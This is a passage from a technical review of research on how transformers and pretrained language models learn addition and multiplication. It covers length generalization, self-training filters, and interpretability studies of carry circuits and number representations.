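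The researchers trained six-layer models on 500,000 products of numbers with up to ten digits. For products of up to 20 by 15 digits, median accuracy over four runs was at least 78.55%. In the abstract, they claim generalization to two to three times the trained length for multiplication and for adding many numbers, but at this accuracy one operand is twice the trained length and the other is one and a half times. The test is still demanding because the working and answer for a 20 × 15-digit product take about 870 tokens. If errors were independent, 78.55% accuracy would mean about one wrong token in 3,600.

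The scratchpad and coupled positions each helped much less alone. Models that used the scratchpad with either FIRE or no position code solved some products of two 12-digit numbers but little beyond that length. Models with coupled positions but no scratchpad failed even within the trained range, though they could handle slightly longer numbers when one operand was short. For addition, coupled positions alone had taken models from 30 digits to 200, since lining up the digits was nearly the whole difficulty. Multiplication also requires the model to combine a growing number of digit pairs, and the scratchpad spreads that work over many tokens.

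The failure within the trained range is puzzling, because McLeish and colleagues had no such trouble at up to 15 digits with a similar position code and no scratchpad. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* suggests that a difference in how the two programs implement attention may be responsible, and also mentions the looped layers. The amount of training may also explain the difference. McLeish and colleagues used 20 million examples and 192 hours of graphics-card time, while the paper's own experiments used 500,000 examples and at most 12 hours. Its comparison between ingredients is therefore good evidence about what helps with a modest amount of training, but not about what coupled positions could do without a scratchpad after much longer training.

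### Training on the model's own answers

In self-improvement, a model answers problems slightly harder than those it has trained on, adds its answers to the training data, and trains again. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this to extend multiplication from five digits to ten. Their models have six layers and no positional encoding, and they write out the rows and running sums of the multiplication. The first training set contains correct products of up to 5 × 5 digits, and the models generate all the answers added after that.

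Going straight to 6 × 6 digits worked badly, so the researchers lengthened one operand first, adding 6 × 1-digit and 1 × 6-digit problems to the training data, then 6 × 2 and 2 × 6, and so on. After seven rounds, the models still got only 13.7% of 6 × 6-digit products right. Their wrong answers had gone into the training data and led to more wrong answers. Errors did less harm in reversed addition, where the same method took the models from 16 digits to 100 without any check on the answers.

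Two filters kept the errors in multiplication under control, and neither requires knowing the correct product.

- The length filter discards any output more than ten tokens shorter than the longest in its batch. Most wrong outputs are too short because the model has skipped a step.
- The voting filter uses five models trained with different random seeds and keeps an answer only if at least four of them agree on it.

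On 5 × 6-digit products, the five models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Voting works because a product can be wrong in many ways, so unrelated errors would almost never produce the same wrong answer four times. The 6.7% of passing answers that were wrong therefore show that the models share some mistakes. With both filters, the models were almost perfect at 6 × 6 digits after seven rounds and at 9 × 9 after 31. A faster schedule reached 10 × 10 in 19 rounds.

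Lee and colleagues describe this as "an automated form of dataset priming". In priming, researchers supply correct long products, whereas here the correct answers at each new length come from models trained only on shorter products. Those models must already be able to solve some of the longer problems. The filters pick out their correct answers, and further training makes the models reliable at that length. This is much closer to releasing an ability than to teaching one, although it happens gradually and the final model has trained on products as long as those in its test. The written steps may also account for part of the difference, since Jelassi and colleagues' models had to produce the whole answer at once.

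### Learning from every step of a calculation

The longest decimal products come from a different kind of model, a small network that moves around a two-dimensional grid of symbols (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*). At each step the network reads the symbol in its current cell, updates its internal state, writes a symbol in that cell, and then stays or moves to a neighbouring cell. It learns by imitating a hand-written program for long multiplication. The training data contain the program's reads, writes and moves, but not its internal states.

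The network has about 162,000 parameters and was trained on 10,000 calculations with numbers of up to five digits. It made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 180 digits, where each calculation takes around 500,000 steps and the graphics card ran out of memory. The network can reach a distant digit through a series of one-cell moves, so it doesn't have to work out the digit's position. Wei's automaton also relied on local steps and detailed supervision, but it started with the partial products on the grid, whereas this network has to produce them.

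Papazov and colleagues point out that no general procedure can verify that such a network follows the program on every input. At each length, they tested ten random pairs of numbers and 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777 × 444, because repeated digits had proved the hardest. A network that failed on 2% of such products would still pass all 110 tests about one time in nine. The researchers also helped the network by giving its internal state 108 dimensions to match the 108 states of the program it was imitating.

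## Inferences from errors checked against the insides of models

Most of the explanations so far rest on scores, wrong answers and the effects of retraining. Researchers have also examined the internals of several models that add, and some of their findings relate directly to the errors those models make. The best of these studies test their description of a circuit by intervening on it. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many problems. Activation patching copies a component's output from one problem into the network's run on another, as Satariyan and colleagues did with carries in multiplication.

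### A circuit that reaches two columns down

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. The model writes the highest digit first, so it has to predict the carries. They found that it takes a shortcut by working out each carry from only the two nearest columns.

1. One head attends to the two thousands digits and supplies the last digit of their sum.
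2. Another attends to the hundreds digits and registers whether they add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
3. The third attends to the tens digits and registers whether they add up to 10 or more.
4. The feed-forward part adds a carry if the hundreds produce one themselves, or if they add up to 9 and the tens produce one.

In 44445 + 55555 = 100000, the units add up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9, so one carry runs the whole length of the sum. The circuit should get the lowest three digits right, because the units are within its reach. From the thousands upward, every column within its reach adds up to 9, so it should miss the carry and output 099000. This prediction is less firm for the top two digits, where the model uses a variant that Quirke and Barez did not work out. Consistent with this account, the model had low loss on sums such as 45 + 55, where the carry passes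 through one column, and high loss on sums such as 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The training data contained extra sums with long carries, so their rarity alone doesn't explain the failure.

The ablations support some parts of the description better than others. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds a column's own digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. Ablating all three heads at one token position mostly spoiled a single answer digit. Quirke and Barez say the last step, in which the feed-forward part would have to store 60 combinations for each digit, is a conjecture they have not proven.

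As a further check, the column rules imply that a circuit with this reach should get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports 12,621 errors in a million sums, or 1.26%, for a one-layer model of the same kind. If the test sums were random, the two rates agree closely.

Oddly, the follow-up gives 0901 as the one-layer model's answer to 555 + 446. A circuit that checked only the next lower column for a carry would produce 0901, whereas the two-column circuit would produce 0001. But a one-column circuit would get about 17% of random sums wrong, so the model's error rate favours the original two-column description.

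### Undecided columns in two-layer models

Adding a second layer removed the failure, and a five-digit model with two layers made no errors in a million sums. Adding heads, training on more sums with long carries, or putting a few extra tokens before the answer did not fix the one-layer model. But Hattie Zhou and colleagues fixed a similar failure on long carries by changing only the training data. Two models can make the same kind of error for different reasons, one because it has too few layers and the other because a shortcut worked well enough on its training data.

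The two-layer models sort columns into those that certainly produce a carry, those that certainly don't, and those that add up to 9, which are undecided. An undecided column produces a carry only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are undecided and the units produce a carry, so the carry reaches the thousands. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models of different sizes, each for numbers of a fixed length between 5 and 15 digits, and found components for all these steps in every accurate model that could add.

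They tested the carry more closely in four of the models. When they patched in a state that changed only the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. Control patches that left the carry alone had no such effect. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but with a random 48 components it retained none. In a harsher version of the test, which used outputs from other problems instead of averages, it retained 62%.

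These experiments also show that ablating one head at a time can mislead. Several heads carry the same information, so removing any one of them does little. In a model that also subtracted, the researchers' first map left out about ten heads that mattered only as a group. If they had stopped at single ablations, they would have concluded that those heads played no part.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer encoders divide addition into steps in a similar way. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carry, and the final feed-forward block adds it.

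A model with a correct carry circuit may still fail to add longer numbers. Quirke and colleagues' maps assign each step to particular token positions, and their tests use the length each model was trained on. A model with every component they describe could fail on numbers one digit longer because no component collects the digits of the new column. A collapse in accuracy at eleven digits therefore doesn't show that a model has no procedure for carrying.

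### One digit of lookahead in pretrained models

Pretrained language models face the same problem as the one-layer model, since they also write the highest digit first. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), they deal with it by looking only one column ahead. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the model can't tell from them whether the first digit is 3 or 4. Under the proposed rule, it then picks one of the two at random.

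The rule predicts which sums should be hard, and Baeumel and colleagues tested it on five sets of 100 three-digit sums. The table shows first-digit accuracy as a percentage.

| Type of sum | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens do not add up to 9 (three sets) | 100 | 100 | 99–100 | 99–100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units (246 + 155) | 50 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
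| Tens add up to 9, no carry (256 + 142) | 50 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma, which read numbers one digit at a time, make nearly all their first-digit errors where the rule predicts. But they still get the first digit right there much more than half the time. A rule that ignores the units can't distinguish the sums in the last two rows, so its accuracies on the two should add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, far more than chance would produce with 100 sums of each type. Both models must therefore make some use of the units, though their lookahead beyond one digit is weak.

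This gap does not appear in the paper's overall prediction. Baeumel and colleagues predict that the rule will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%, but they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%. Gemma scored higher than that, above 97%, both with and without a worked example in the prompt.

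Baeumel and colleagues used linear probes to look inside the models. A probe could recover the answer's units digit from the state in which Mistral or Gemma writes the first digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They conclude that the models disregard the units at this point. However, the model needs only the carry to write the first digit, and the carry is the same for 7 + 5 and 8 + 9 although the units digits differ. A probe for the carry would be a fairer test. The study also has no interventions, so it can't show whether the models use the information the probes did find.

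Adding more numbers at once should make the rule fail more often, because larger carries leave more totals ambiguous. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible totals are ambiguous. When the prompt included a worked example, first-digit accuracy fell roughly as predicted. With eight or more numbers, the models did worse than the rule. Baeumel and colleagues suspect this is because the training data lacked such sums.

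The same Llama 3 model performed differently on short and long sums. It reads and writes three-digit numbers as single tokens, and it made no first-digit errors on the two hard types of three-digit sum. Six-digit numbers take two tokens each, so the model has to write the upper three digits of the answer before the lower three. On these sums, accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply when a carry began in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634, but not when the carry began in the hundreds. The model can evidently follow a chain of carries within one token but has trouble when the chain crosses into another.

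Even so, the six-digit test can't distinguish a model that guesses the carry from one that always treats it as zero, because it includes no sums whose hundreds digits add up to 9 with no incoming carry. Patching would also help here. If copying the state from a sum with the right carry corrected the thousands digit, that would show that the later layers can use the carry but the earlier ones failed to compute it.

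Errors are harder to interpret when a test changes the notation instead of the carries. *Semantic Deception* (2025) presents sums of three to five digits in invented symbols, with a dictionary that defines them. The model has to translate the sum before it can add, so a wrong answer may come from the translation rather than the addition.

### Circles and narrow rules in the same models

Two-digit sums reveal less about a pretrained model's method, since each number is a single token and the model gives the answer in one step. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. These scores are little evidence of how the models add, and column addition would be a natural guess.

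The models represent each number by its position on several circles and along a line, a combination the researchers call a helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, much like the Fourier components that Bai and colleagues found in their multiplication network. Adding 6 to 8 on the circle of 10 means moving six tenths of the way round, from 8 to 4, the last digit of 14. The circle of 100 and the line represent the number's size. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together at the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

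To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's internal state with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21. Copying the entire true state raised it by 8.34, and using a general-purpose compression of that state raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore keeps most of what the model uses, at least for numbers below 100. At 100, GPT-J's representation changes abruptly, which suggests that the model treats three-digit numbers differently, so a method found on short numbers may not extend to longer ones even when each number is a single token.

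In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe some of the same models in quite different terms. They traced correct answers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 to individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward layers. Many neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to other properties, such as the first number being even. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they make 158 the most likely token.

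About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, and the researchers could assign 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated patterns.

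Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see a definite algorithm. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different scales. To read a position on the circle of ten, a network would need neurons such as one that responds to sums ending in 4, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that their helices also account for the inputs of individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism. Interventions can show that a component matters and still leave open whether the method is an algorithm or a set of heuristics.

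The heuristics also explain correct answers better than wrong ones. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correctly answered problems with 50 failures and expected the failures to have too few relevant neurons, but on average they had more. The neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer when the model failed. This is a reasonable explanation, but it can't be used to predict from the numbers alone which problems will fail. The lookahead rule does make that kind of prediction, though the evidence for it from inside the models is much weaker.

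### A model's explanation of its own sum

Another way to study how a model adds is to ask it, though its explanation may not match its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced addition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, a rough size in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When they asked the model how it added, its answer described the method taught in school, carrying from the units to the tens.

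The explanation gives a correct way to add but is a poor description of how the model did this calculation. Models learn to write explanations from text in which people explain sums, and that training doesn't require the explanations to match the models' own circuits. The same caution applies to written working, since Dziri and colleagues found that, at one problem size GPT-3 hadn't been trained on, most of its correct products followed working that contained a mistake. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, though, the steps a model writes before its answer can at least affect that answer.

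In the two-path method, the rough estimate has to fall within five of the true sum to select the right number, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. That is easy for 36 + 59, but for ten-digit numbers, an estimate that good would already contain nearly the whole answer. A model that adds long numbers must therefore do something more, and success on two-digit sums gives little indication of what that is.

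### From small models to pretrained ones

The evidence that small and large models share circuits for addition is mixed. Kruthoff reports "suggestive evidence" of the carry circuit in three language models with 7 billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds in pretrained models. One experiment transplants the state of the tens circuit from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578. An answer of 528 would mean that the transplant changed only the tens digit, and 628 that it also transferred the carry. The researchers take their results as further evidence for circuits tied to digit positions. Quirke and colleagues, however, "make no transfer claim" for their small models, and point to Claude 3.5 Haiku's mixture of lookup tables and rough estimates as a different solution.

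Even if the circuits were alike, the repairs might not work in large models, partly because of how those models split numbers into tokens. Position coupling, Abacus embeddings and index hints all label single digits, but in a model with three-digit tokens, most digits have no token of their own. The columns may not line up either. If a tokenizer cuts numbers into threes from the left, 123456 becomes 123 and 456, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, so the units digit shares a token with its neighbours in the first number but has its own in the second. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work in which cutting numbers from the right improved arithmetic, a repair that has no equivalent in models that read one digit at a time.

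Another difficulty is that ordinary text puts the highest digit first, so while a model is writing a number, the text doesn't yet show whether the first digit stands for hundreds or millions. Abacus embeddings avoid this by reversing every number, which is easy in a data set of sums but awkward in a model that also has to write dates and prices. Large models may also use their addition circuits for other tasks. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and converting the result to February. Changing how the model represents numbers could therefore improve or harm abilities unrelated to written sums, and experiments that train only on arithmetic would not reveal these effects.

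A model that works through the digits in writing, starting from the units, doesn't have to predict carries. Mistral and Gemma made their lookahead errors when answering immediately, so fixing those errors might do little for a model that reasons at length.

Written steps were not always enough, though. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried explicit position markers and finely divided steps on the large pretrained models of the time. Neither fully solved even the simplest addition task in their tests. Those models are now old, but the result separates being given position hints from being trained to use them. The small-model experiments combine the two. Yongchao Zhou's networks were given index hints and trained to use them, with no other text to learn.
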